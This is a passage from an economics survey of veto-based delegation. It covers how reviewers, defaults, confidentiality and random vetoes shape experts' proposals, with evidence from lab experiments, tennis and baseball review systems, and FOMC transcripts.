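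At that threshold, a success raises the market's estimated probability that the adviser is able from 0.50 to 0.56, and a failure lowers it to 0.40. Recommending the safe option leaves it at 0.50. An adviser who is 51 percent confident in the risky project expects an average estimate of 0.48 from recommending it, so the safe option is better for the adviser's reputation. The market judges every risky recommendation by the average one, which succeeds 63 percent of the time, and the least confident adviser expects to succeed less often.

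Suppose a reviewer inside the organization vetoes some of the bad projects but never a good one. If the market hears of a veto, it learns that the adviser backed a bad project, as it would have from a failure, so the adviser's reputation still falls to 0.40. The review then saves the organization money without making the adviser any less afraid for their reputation.

If the veto is confidential, the market sees only that no risky project went ahead, which usually means the adviser recommended the safe option. When the reviewer catches 4 percent of bad projects, the adviser's reputation after a confidential veto is about 0.499. The adviser therefore risks less by proposing a doubtful project.

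A veto reduces what the organization has to pay for bolder advice. With 4 percent detection, a public veto removes about 57 percent of the extra incentive the adviser needs, because the review also spares the adviser some of the direct costs of failure. A confidential veto removes about 81 percent. Lukyanov and colleagues find that the cheapest way to supply the rest is to protect the adviser after a failure, for example by guaranteeing continued employment. A bonus for success goes mostly to confident advisers who would have recommended the project anyway. In the example without review, protection after failure costs 39 percent less than a bonus.

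The case for confidentiality holds only while the adviser is too cautious. In the illustration, confidential review fully offsets that excess caution once it catches about 5 percent of bad projects, and public review does so at about 7 percent. At higher rates, the adviser becomes too bold for the organization's chosen threshold. The organization would then have to pay the adviser to be more cautious, and secrecy could make that more expensive. Most organizations would hope to catch more than 5 percent of bad projects, so the range in which the result applies may be narrow, as Lukyanov and colleagues acknowledge.

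They also assume that advisers don't know their own ability. If advisers knew it, they might take too many risks instead of too few, and there would be less reason to protect them.

This result doesn't apply directly to an agency that wants more regulation than the court does, because such an agency isn't timid. Part of the penalty for a veto may be the embarrassment of a public defeat, which confidentiality would reduce. But where exaggeration is too common for the principal to approve every proposal, a lower penalty would make the principal veto more often without reducing its loss. Courts would also find it hard to strike down a rule in secret.

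### Should the principal blur its own information?

The principal can also control what the expert learns about the principal's situation. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, consider a company whose headquarters must choose the capacity of a new product line. A regional manager knows how ready the local suppliers are. Headquarters can commission a study of future demand, which both sides will see before the manager gives advice.

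The study affects how honestly the manager will describe suppliers, even though it contains nothing about them. The manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. So when the study shows strong demand, the manager has more reason to overstate local readiness, and headquarters has more reason to doubt the manager's report.

The manager can't prove anything and headquarters makes the decision itself, so headquarters can believe only rough statements. Suppose readiness is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let μ be the expected gap between the capacities the two sides want. The manager can credibly distinguish j levels of readiness only if μ is below 1 ÷ [2j(j − 1)]. This limit is 1/4 for two levels, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. With a gap of 0.146, for example, the manager can credibly report only whether readiness is above or below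 0.21. With a gap above 1/4, headquarters can't believe anything the manager says about readiness.

In Jain and Roy's main example, the gap is 0.0249 when demand is weak and 0.26 when it is strong, and the probability of strong demand is about 23 percent. A fully revealing study would let the manager distinguish five levels if demand is weak and none if it is strong. The best study is less precise and has two possible reports. After one, demand is almost certainly weak, and the manager can distinguish four levels. After the other, strong demand is about as likely as weak demand, which lowers the expected gap to 0.146 and lets the manager distinguish two levels.

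| Study | Principal's normalized loss |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.0257 |
| Full revelation | 0.0243 |
| Best blurred study | 0.0227 |

Headquarters forecasts less accurately with the blurred study, but the better advice it gets more than makes up for this. Blurring helps because advice gets worse in steps as the conflict grows, so headquarters gains by keeping the manager away from the points where a level is about to disappear. Blurring can't reduce the average conflict, because Bayes' rule keeps that average the same.

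Jain and Roy calculate that some blurring is best in about 38 percent of a wide range of cases. Studies like the one in the example, where neither report settles the question, are best in only about 7 percent of cases, and they cut the loss by at most about 10 percent. The gains also depend on the two sides reaching the most informative equilibrium available. If the manager's advice is meaningless after every report, blurring the report doesn't help.

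The way the two sides communicate also matters. Headquarters should reveal everything about demand if a well-designed neutral mediator passes on the manager's advice. But it may do best with no study if it can commit in advance to how it will respond to advice.

Headquarters can keep its raw forecast data private and publish only a coarse summary. The manager's incentives then depend on the summary alone, and headquarters can still use the full data when it chooses the capacity. Jain and Roy find that blurring the information this way doesn't reduce precision.

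A principal with a veto can also gain from blurring, but it can't keep the data for itself. In the three-state model with a largest state of 1.5 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, suppose the bias is 0.3 in good economic times and 0.6 in bad times, with equal probability. If nobody knows which times are coming, the expected bias is 0.45, so truthful proposals pass and the principal's expected loss is 0.225. If a public forecast reveals which are coming, the expert exaggerates in bad times, and the expected loss rises to about 0.268.

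The principal's loss is 0.295 if only the principal sees the forecast, the worst of the three cases. It would veto a truthful proposal of 1 in bad times, and the expert, who can't tell good times from bad, protects itself by exaggerating in both. Private data does not harm Jain and Roy's headquarters because headquarters uses it only to adjust the capacity it chooses after hearing the advice. In the veto game, private data affects whether the principal vetoes an honest proposal.

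## Can a better-designed veto avoid the harm?

A principal that can't stop an expert from adjusting its proposals may still change what follows a veto. In one example of exaggeration, the states 0, 1 and 1.5 have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the bias is 0.6. A veto leaves the roads with no camera rule, and the principal loses 0.445 on average under review, compared with 0.36 under full delegation. Suppose the legislature changes the default to 1, so that large vehicles need cameras unless the court approves a different rule.

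In state 0, the department proposes no requirement, and the court accepts because the default would be much too strict. In state 1, the department already wants the default. In state 1.5, it would like cameras in every vehicle. But it would propose that rule only in this state, so the court would know the state and veto the rule, because the default is closer to the court's target of 0.9. The department therefore settles for the default. The court's expected loss falls to 0.22, less than half of what it was, although the court can still only accept or veto.

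### When the default is fixed

To study defaults more generally, economists usually let the state take any value from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The principal wants the policy to equal the state, and the expert wants it higher by the bias, b. Under full delegation, the policy is always b higher than the principal wants, which gives the principal a loss of b².

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest, b, is extreme. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates the result for a fixed default, p0. Full delegation is better whenever b is at most (1 − p0)/3. When b is larger, the veto is better for a principal that isn't too averse to risk.

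Suppose b is 0.2 and the default is 0.3. An honest proposal of 0.5 would reveal that the state is 0.3, so the principal would veto it and get exactly what it wants. It would also veto every other honest proposal between 0.3 and 0.7. The expert foresees these vetoes, so it changes what it proposes.

| State | Policy | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | State + 0.2 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.013 |
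| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.053 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.093 |
| Above 0.9 | State + 0.2 | 0.040 |

The expert appeases the principal in some states, such as 0.2, where it wants 0.4 but proposes 0.3. It exaggerates in others, such as 0.4, where it wants 0.6 but proposes 0.7. With the veto, the policy is still 0.2 too high on average, but the error now varies from state to state, which raises the expected loss to 0.051. The formulas in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2016) imply a loss of b² + 4b³/3 for any default between b and 1 − 3b.

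This comparison depends on which equilibrium the parties play. Dessein used the most informative one then known, and Lubensky and Schmidbauer later proved that no other is more informative. But they point out that it isn't the best for the principal. In another equilibrium of the example, the principal refuses every rule stricter than 0.7, the expert proposes 0.7 in every state above 0.3, and the principal's expected loss is only 0.037.

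But the principal would then have to treat a proposal of 1.1 as a sign that the state is low, even though only an expert in a state above 0.7 could gain by making it. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion implies that the principal should accept that proposal, so the principal's refusal isn't credible with a default of 0.3.

### Why another model favours the veto

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion. In this model, the veto is better than full delegation for any feasible bias if it stops the expert from proposing low-quality projects that the expert would otherwise carry out, and if such projects are common enough. Marino's examples include school districts that need voters to approve their spending proposals.

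Both results can appear in the same example. In states between 0.1 and 0.3, the expert proposes the default instead of a policy change, which cuts the principal's average loss there from 0.040 to 0.013. Those states have a total probability of 0.2 when all states are equally likely. If we raise it to 0.5 and shrink the other probabilities in proportion, the expert behaves as before, but the principal's expected loss under review is 0.037. The veto is better than full delegation when those states have a probability above about 0.43.

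Mylovanov attributes the two models' different conclusions to the defaults they assume. If the principal can choose the default, a veto need not be worse than any other arrangement. Lubensky and Schmidbauer reply that the important difference is in how likely the various states are, and they reverse Dessein's ranking without changing the default, as the example does. Changing either the default or the probabilities can reverse the ranking, but a principal usually has more control over the default.

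### Choosing the default

A principal with full commitment could publish a list of permitted policies, let the expert choose from it, and never intervene. If b is 0.2, the best list contains every policy up to 0.8.

Gaps in the list would do harm. If the principal banned policies between 0.4 and 0.6, the expert would choose 0.4 in states from 0.2 to 0.3, and 0.6 in states from 0.3 to 0.4. The policy would still be 0.2 too high on average in those states, but the loss would rise from 0.040 to 0.043.

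A ceiling does help. If the ceiling is c, the expert chooses c in every state above c − b. The best single policy for those states is their average, (c − b + 1)/2, which equals the ceiling when c = 1 − b.

A veto produces the same policies if the principal sets the default at 1 − b, or 0.8 in the example. In states below 0.6, the expert proposes what it wants. The principal knows that the proposal is 0.2 too high but accepts it because the default is even higher. In states above 0.6, the expert proposes the default.

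The principal therefore loses 0.04 in the lower 60 percent of states. In the rest, the policy is 0.8 and the principal's target is between 0.6 and 1, for an average loss of 0.2²/3, or about 0.013. The expected loss is about 0.029, compared with 0.040 under full delegation. For any bias b up to 1/2, the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, so this default reduces the loss from full delegation by exactly as much as a middling default increases it.

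The principal accepts honest proposals because a veto would be worse, so it doesn't have to promise to accept them, which an expert wouldn't believe anyway. Its refusal of stricter rules is also credible. If it accepted 0.9, the expert would propose 0.9 in every state above 0.65. Those states average 0.825, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.9, so the principal would prefer to veto the proposal.

| Default, with a bias of 0.2 | Principal's expected loss in the most informative equilibrium |
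|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.051 |
| 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.035 |

A default that is somewhat too strict is fairly safe. Mylovanov shows that with any default from 1 − b up to 1, the principal still does better than under full delegation. With a milder default, the principal is tempted to overrule too much. If the expert proposed honestly, the principal would veto every proposal between p0 and p0 + 2b, knowing that the default was closer to its own target. The expert would then stop proposing honestly.

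More power would hurt the principal for the same reason. Suppose it could impose either 0.8 or 0.5 after a veto. It would then use 0.5 to overrule honest proposals just above 0.5, and the expert would stop making them. Mylovanov finds that the principal should be able to impose only the most extreme of the policies it wants to leave open to the expert.

The best default also becomes stricter as the bias, b, gets smaller. At a bias of 0.05, it is 0.95. Setting the default correctly matters less when the bias is small, because it cuts the loss by a fraction 4b/3. The reduction is 27 percent at a bias of 0.2 but only 7 percent at 0.05.

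### What the principal has to give up

This method still requires the principal to commit to a default in advance and give up the power to rewrite proposals. A court that can only strike down rules already lacks the power to rewrite them, but somebody else, such as the legislature, would have to set the default.

Legislatures sometimes choose defaults deliberately. Mylovanov cites a 2006 appropriation act that gave the US Department of Homeland Security $340 million for a system to track visitors and immigrants, but barred it from using $160 million of that until congressional committees approved a spending plan. In effect, Congress set the default at $180 million. But if the department wanted to spend more than Congress did, the best default in the model would be high, close to what the department would choose when the need was greatest. The example doesn't show that legislatures choose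 that kind of default.

Specifying one default is also much simpler than listing every permitted policy. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a kind of veto that Congress held over agency decisions. Justice White argued in dissent that without it, Congress would have to write laws detailed enough to cover endless special circumstances or hand its lawmaking role to the agencies.

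### Where a strict default fails

A strict default works well when the expert always wants more than the principal. But some experts are more moderate than the principal, wanting more in low states and less in high ones. In Mylovanov's example, the expert wants half the state plus 1/4, and the permitted policies run from 1/3 to 2/3. With a default of 2/3, the principal would veto an honest proposal of 0.65, because it would reveal a state of 0.8.

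A default of 1/2 can reproduce this list, although Mylovanov concludes that no default can. Each of the expert's proposals then lies between the default and what the principal wants, so the principal accepts it. If the principal believes that a proposal outside the list comes from state 1/2, it can veto that proposal. Preferences that cross in this way therefore rule out the extreme default but not the veto itself.

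A more general difficulty is that there can be multiple equilibria. With a bias of 0.2 and a default of 0.8, the expert might propose 0.8 in every state because it expects the principal to veto anything else. The principal's expected loss would then be 0.173, more than four times its loss under full delegation. This outcome isn't very plausible, because only an expert in a state below 0.4 could gain from proposing 0.4, and the principal should accept that proposal in all of those states. Lubensky and Schmidbauer also show that with this default, both parties prefer the equilibrium with honest proposals below 0.8 to any other.

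A published list makes this kind of misunderstanding less likely because the expert doesn't have to guess what the principal will accept. When one party can veto the other, they can achieve something similar by writing down what they expect, as Congress and NASA have done for how NASA should spend its funds.

### Vetoing at random

Some experts want the same policy in every state. A financial adviser, for instance, might want to sell every client the product with the highest commission. A strict default does not help here, because the adviser will always propose the same product. Hu and Lei (2025), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, show that a principal can still get honest proposals by committing to veto some of them at random.

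In their example, a policy maker chooses between a mild policy, an aggressive policy and the default. There are two equally likely states, and each new policy is right in one of them. The policy maker gets 1 from the right policy, −3 from the wrong one and 0 from the default. In either state, the adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild policy and 0 from the default.

The principal announces that it will always approve the mild policy and approve the aggressive policy half the time. The adviser then gets 1 on average from either proposal and has no reason to lie. If the adviser proposes the right policy in each state, the principal gets 1 in the mild state and an average of 1/2 in the aggressive state, or 3/4 overall.

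| Arrangement | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Full delegation | −1 |
| Expert ignored | 0 |
| Review without commitment, best equilibrium | 1/3 |
| Random veto with commitment | 3/4 |

Without commitment, the principal can still veto half of the aggressive proposals, but only if it is indifferent between approving and vetoing them. To make it indifferent, the adviser has to propose the aggressive policy in a third of the cases where the mild one is right. Aggressive proposals are then worth nothing to the principal on average, so its whole payoff comes from the mild proposals.

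With commitment, the principal knows that every aggressive proposal is right but still has to reject half of them, because an expert who expected it to accept them all would always propose the aggressive policy. The principal therefore has to promise to reject proposals it would prefer to accept, the reverse of the promise it needed in the earlier examples. A public lottery might make this promise credible, though a court would have trouble defending a lottery.

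The method also requires the principal to know the adviser's payoffs exactly. If the aggressive policy were worth 2.1 to the adviser instead of 2, the adviser would propose it every time. This is less of a problem if the adviser cares at least a little about choosing the right policy.

Hu and Lei find that the principal can't improve on vetoes by using a more complicated rule if it is more averse to risk than the expert when comparing new policies. Such a principal never gains by choosing randomly between two new policies, so it uses only vetoes to keep the expert honest. When policies lie on a line, it vetoes only when the state is above some threshold.

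### When the proposer doesn't know what will pass

The experts in these models know the principal's preferences, but a real department may not know which judges will hear its case or how sceptical they will be. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies a proposer who faces this kind of uncertainty. The proposer always wants a policy of 1, the default is 0, and only the principal knows its own ideal policy.

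Suppose the principal's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the proposer can make only one proposal, its best choice is 2/3, which the principal accepts if its ideal is above 1/3. The proposer's expected loss is then 0.407, and the principal's is 0.037. If the proposer instead offers a menu of every policy from 0 to 1, the principal chooses its own ideal, so the proposer's expected loss falls to 0.333 and the principal's falls to zero. The proposer gets less than 2/3 in some cases where the principal would have accepted 2/3, but it gets a smaller change in the cases where the principal would have vetoed 2/3.

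Offering the whole range is best for the proposer if high ideals are no more likely than low ones, or if the proposer is risk-averse enough. If high ideals are more likely and the proposer's loss equals the distance from 1, the proposer does best to offer only 1. In many intermediate cases, the best menu runs from some minimum up to 1.

The minimum rises when the principal is more likely to agree with the proposer. The proposer offers a choice only to avoid a veto, so it offers less choice when a veto is less likely. In most theories of delegation, by contrast, people with similar goals give each other more freedom because they want to use each other's knowledge.

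Kartik and colleagues apply the model to prosecutors, who can let a jury convict on a lesser charge, and to search committees that put forward several candidates. A menu is less useful when the proposer also knows something the principal doesn't. In the three-state example at the start of this section, suppose the default is 0 and the department always offers the court all three camera rules. The court then learns nothing about the state and picks no new requirement. Its expected loss is 0.52, the same as if it had ignored the department.

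A proposer can also try to change the principal's mind before the vote. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), neither side knows at first which policy would be best for the principal. The proposer designs a study, and the principal sees the result before deciding.

Suppose the principal's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Its average is 0, so without a study the principal rejects every positive proposal. The proposer's best study reveals only whether the ideal is above −1/3, which it is two times in three. In that case the ideal averages 1/3, and the principal is just willing to accept a policy of 2/3. The study reduces the proposer's expected loss from 1 to 0.407.

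The principal gains nothing from this study because, after a favourable result, it is indifferent between the proposal and the default. Its expected loss stays at 0.333. If the study revealed the principal's ideal exactly, and only the principal saw the result, the proposer would still offer 2/3, but the principal could reject the offer whenever its ideal was below 1/3. Its expected loss would then fall to 0.185. A court in this position should therefore ask for the full crash data, even if the department's summary is accurate.

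The proposer also has to commit to the study's design before it knows the answer, and then report the result truthfully. A statement from an expert who already knew the state couldn't replace the study, because the expert would claim the favourable result every time.

### Yes-or-no projects

Many vetoes concern a single project of fixed size, such as a loan application. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study an expert who has imperfect evidence about whether a project is good and gains more from a good one than the principal does.

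In a numerical version of the model, suppose 40 percent of projects are good. The principal gains 1 from a good project and the expert gains 1.5, while each loses 1 from a bad one. The expert recommends a project if the evidence implies at least a 40 percent chance that it is good, but the principal would prefer a threshold of 50 percent. With the pattern of evidence in Garfagnini and colleagues' examples, the principal gets 0.15 on average by following every recommendation. It would get 0.16 if it could see the evidence itself, and nothing if it rejected every project.

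The principal therefore always follows the advice, and the outcome is the same as under full delegation. The expert can't exaggerate by proposing a larger project, and the principal learns only whether the evidence passed the expert's threshold. If a good project were worth more than 6 to the expert, the expert would recommend so many bad projects that the principal would ignore the advice and reject everything. Full delegation would then be worse than review. Garfagnini and colleagues therefore find that keeping the final decision never hurts a principal who is considering a single project and has no evidence of its own.

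A principal with its own evidence should ask for advice before deciding, rather than hold a simultaneous vote in which the project goes ahead only if both sides approve. In such a vote, the expert's choice matters only when the principal has also voted yes, so the expert can count on the principal's evidence being favourable and approves weaker projects. Advice matters most when the principal's evidence is inconclusive, so an expert giving advice has reason to be more careful. Garfagnini and colleagues find that advice is always better for the principal than a simultaneous vote. Advice with more than two grades, such as weak, moderate and strong, can also be better than letting the expert decide the cases in which the principal is unsure.

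With two rival projects, a larger bias doesn't always strengthen the case for a veto. *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games* (Chiba and Leong, 2023) models an expert and a principal who can disagree both about which project is better and about whether either is worth its cost. These two conflicts can offset each other, so a larger bias towards one project sometimes makes the expert's advice more honest. As that bias grows, the principal can therefore switch more than once between preferring full delegation and preferring a veto.

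## What do experiments and field data show?

Almost any theory of oversight predicts that experts behave differently when somebody checks their work. The veto model predicts more specifically that experts will change their proposals once a reviewer can veto them, and that some of the proposals that pass will leave the reviewer worse off than honest ones would have. It also predicts that the reviewer will veto very few proposals, even when many are distorted.

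In the three-state model, the clearest sign of exaggeration would be a shortage of moderate proposals. In the main example, where the largest state is 1.5 and the bias is 0.6, a tenth of all proposals under full delegation are for a rule of 1, but none are under review. A researcher can't tell whether a single proposal of 1.5 is exaggerated without knowing the state, which the model assumes only the expert knows. An experimenter can know the state by drawing it at random, and in some sports a camera records it, but there is no similar record of how much rear-facing cameras were needed on vehicles.

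### Why a low veto rate proves little

In the three-state model, even if a court upholds nearly every rule, it doesn't follow that the court defers to the agency or that the two agree.

| What the expert does | Largest state | Bias | Share of proposals vetoed | Principal's loss, compared with full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes truthfully | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0% | The same |
| Appeases | 3 | 0.8 | 0% | 0.12 lower |
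| Exaggerates whenever the state is 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0% | 0.085 higher |
| Proposes nothing | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0% | 0.54 lower |
| Exaggerates half the time, penalty 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 25% | 0.10 higher |
| Exaggerates half the time, penalty 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 0.10 higher |

In the second row, the threat of a veto has already stopped a rule that the department wanted. In the third, the court accepts every proposal because it can't tell which ones to reject. The last two rows show that a change in the veto rate is also hard to interpret.

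Real veto rates also depend on which decisions come up for review. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, with a camera system making the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever a challenge fails. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53.6 percent of 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games succeeded. Players challenge only about four calls a game and pick ones that look wrong, so this figure is not the umpires' overall error rate.

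Players also let stand many calls that the system would have overturned. Lee and colleagues point out that a player who doesn't challenge a call may have accepted it, missed the mistake or decided to save the challenge for later. Courts have the same problem because they review only the rules that somebody sues over.

### Do proposals change under review?

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the veto game. Their main sessions involved 320 students in Hong Kong, 120 of whom played a version in which the principal could only accept or reject the expert's proposal. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a state between 0 and 100 and showed it to two of the three players in each group. One of them, the expert, proposed a policy, and the other could comment but not propose. The principal, who hadn't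 seen the state, chose between the proposal and a default of 50.

The principal earned most when the policy equalled the state. The expert wanted the policy to be 10 points above the state in some sessions and 20 points above in others, and the commentator wanted it to be the same distance below.

The students acting as principals used their veto much as the theory predicts. With a fixed default, the principal should reject any honest proposal that exceeds the default by less than twice the bias, and the students rejected more than half of the proposals in that range. They accepted nearly all proposals below 50 and most of those above the range.

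Experts adjusted their proposals only some of the time. Seventy percent of proposals were within half a point of the expert's favourite policy when the bias was 10, and 53 percent were when it was 20. The departures came in the higher states, and some were appeasement, meaning compromises closer to the default. The model also predicts more appeasement when the bias is larger.

Experts exaggerated much more when they could only give advice. In another part of the experiment, the principal heard from both informed players and could then choose any policy. The player who wanted higher policies named their own favourite only 11 percent of the time with a bias of 10 and 20 percent with a bias of 20, and often named a far higher one. Experts have to be more careful with a proposal that can take effect, because they may get what they ask for, so exaggerated advice is poor evidence that experts would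 exaggerate under a veto.

The experiment had no sessions without a veto, so it can't show directly how adding one changes the expert's proposals. Professional tennis offers a before-and-after comparison. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye would confirm or reverse it. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's matches played before these reviews with 589 played under them. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where the ball landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers could check the umpires' original calls in both periods.

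When their calls could be reviewed, umpires called more of the closest balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share that umpires wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

The likely reason is that reversing an "out" call causes more trouble than reversing an "in" call. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the point is usually over. But an "out" call stops the rally, so if the ball was in, the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Umpires who want to avoid this trouble will call doubtful balls in.

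In Turner's model, this would be like a larger penalty for one kind of reversal. But the department in the model wants more regulation than the court does, whereas an umpire has no preference about whether the ball is in or out. The tennis results therefore support the claim that people distort decisions to avoid being overruled, but they don't test what happens when the two sides want different policies.

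Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye review at random, so other explanations are possible. In the full comparison, the change in errors just outside the line exceeded the change just inside it by 14.5 points. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments with matches in both periods, the gap fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Umpires may also have learned from the replays. The published averages imply that, before review, they called "out" roughly 40 percent of balls that landed just inside the line. Calling more balls "in" would partly correct this error, and the shift grew over several months, as it would if umpires were learning. Within matches, umpires reacted more strongly after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call than after it reversed an "in" call. That suggests they particularly disliked having "out" calls reversed, but they also had more to correct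 in their "out" calls.

In baseball, the strike zone that umpires enforced in 2026 moved closer to the reviewing camera system's zone by more than the trend since 2015 would predict, especially at the bottom and outside edges. But the league also redefined the zone that season, so the umpires may just have been following the new rule. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game, but Lee and colleagues found no trace of this at the start of the umpire's next game.

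### Did review leave the principal worse off?

The table compares the principal's losses that Battaglini and colleagues observed in the Hong Kong experiment with those we calculate for full delegation. Losses are squared distances from the principal's target. Under full delegation, the expert would choose the state plus the bias, up to the maximum policy of 100.

| Arrangement | Loss with a bias of 10 | Loss with a bias of 20 |
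|---|---|---|
| Full delegation (calculated) | 93 | 347 |
| Accept or reject, with a commentator | 131 | 368 |
| Principal chooses freely after hearing two informed players | 94 | 307 |
| Principal chooses freely after hearing one informed player | 134 | 383 |
| Expert ignored, policy always 50 (calculated) | 833 | 833 |

Principals with a veto did worse than they would have under full delegation, though far better than if they had ignored the expert. In all eight sessions, four at each of two levels of bias, the average loss was higher than it would have been under full delegation, though only slightly in three of them. At a bias of 10, this agrees with the earlier result that, with a fixed default, full delegation is better when the bias is at most a third of the distance from the default to the highest state, which is about 17 here.

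In theory, the commentator should have made the veto more useful. In the equilibrium that best fits the students' behaviour, the principal's loss is only 73 at the smaller bias and 187 at the larger one, which is lower than under full delegation. The students' actual losses were much higher, and strategic distortion may not be the main reason.

Some of the extra loss came from using the default when the expert's policy would have been better. With a bias of 10 and a state of 70, for instance, the expert's favourite policy is 80, which gives the principal a loss of 100, while the default of 50 gives a loss of 400. Yet the default often took effect in states between 60 and 80. Battaglini and colleagues suggest that principals who heard two contradictory statements sometimes ignored both and chose the default, which was also their best guess without any information.

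Principals did better when they could choose any policy than when they had only a veto. The difference was marginally significant at a bias of 10 but could easily have been chance at a bias of 20. The power to choose helped little with a single adviser, which fits Dessein's finding that a principal often does better by delegating than by listening and then deciding.

In a session with real delegation, some experts might have chosen policies closer to the principal's target, because people in experiments like this one often reveal more than the theory predicts. That would make full delegation look even better, though careless choices would have the opposite effect.

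In tennis, review reduced both kinds of mistake. These are the wrong calls per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line:

| | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, original calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Players' challenges corrected only 34 percent of the wrong "in" calls and 22 percent of the wrong "out" calls, but more calls were still right in the end. This is less surprising than it would be with a veto, because Hawk-Eye replaces a wrong call with the right one, whereas a veto restores a default.

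If umpires had kept calling as before and review had corrected their mistakes at the same rates, 10.2 calls per 100 would still have been wrong. Their reaction to review therefore made review more valuable if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, their reaction made review less valuable.

Umpires' reaction to review can change whether the system is worth buying. Almog and colleagues consider an organization that would pay $50,000 to use Hawk-Eye for a week with about 625 close calls. It values avoiding a wrong "out" call at $400 and a wrong "in" call at $4,000. The system looks worth the money if the organization assumes that umpires won't change their calls, but not if it accounts for their reaction. A principal in the veto game makes the same mistake when it treats the expert's proposals as fixed. In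 tennis, though, the mistake can make review look either better or worse than it is.

### Effort and reputation

Tennis umpires apparently didn't become careless, as experts might, when they could expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate of their original calls was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference small enough to be chance. They seem to have improved on rally shots, where the error rate fell by 2.3 points, but on the closest serves it rose by 7.3 points. Rally shots are slower, so closer attention may help more with them.

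Baseball umpires moved the edge of their strike zone but applied it no more consistently than expected from the earlier trend. Neither study measured effort directly. An umpire has only a moment to watch the ball, so we can learn little from these results about whether a department facing court review would run more crash studies.

Better evidence about preparation comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. In October 1993, most of its members learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected the same for future ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

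Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software that sorts text by topic to study 149 meetings held between 1987 and 2006. Discussions became more scripted and less interactive after the Federal Reserve decided to publish transcripts. The economy was also changing, so they compared how newer and more experienced members reacted at the same meetings. Publication should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation to build.

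The newer members seemed to prepare more. In the first part of each meeting, when everyone presents a view of the economy, they used more numbers and covered more topics. But in the second part, when the chairman states a preferred policy and the others respond, they were more cautious. They spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

Newer members also had more influence over which topics their colleagues, especially Greenspan, went on to discuss. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. That is plausible, but influence over topics doesn't prove that interest-rate decisions improved, and members might also quote more numbers just to look well prepared. Private conversations before the meetings are a less likely explanation, because the results are stronger for regional bank presidents, who work outside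 Washington.

Nobody in this study can veto the committee, so the study provides evidence about effort and reputation but not about distorted proposals. It also can't show whether conformity led to worse decisions, because nobody knows what the right interest rate was at each meeting.

An experiment in Zurich avoids that difficulty. Fehrler and Hughes, in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, had 132 students play in groups of three. Two of them formed a committee that had to say whether a jar was blue or red, and the third observed. Each committee member had a one-in-four chance of being told the right answer, and otherwise got a hint that was right only 55 percent of the time. Choosing red required both votes, so blue won any disagreement. Members earned money according to how likely the observer thought it was that they had been told the answer, and nothing for deciding correctly.

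| What the observer saw | Wrong decisions when the jar was blue | Wrong decisions when the jar was red | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| The decision and each vote | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| The decision, votes and discussion | 16% | 51% | 33% |

When the observer saw everything, many poorly informed members pretended to know the answer. About half of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. Members also tended to stick to their first opinion, since changing it would suggest that they hadn't known. Pairs who disagreed therefore often failed to agree on red, which prevented mistakes when the jar was blue but caused them when it was red.

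Publishing the votes but not the discussion was nearly as bad as publishing everything. The theory had predicted no harm, because members could still share what they knew in private. But well-informed members misreported their evidence in 19 percent of cases, perhaps because they would look better if their partner voted wrongly. A reviewer who publishes only the final votes may therefore fail to protect honest discussion.

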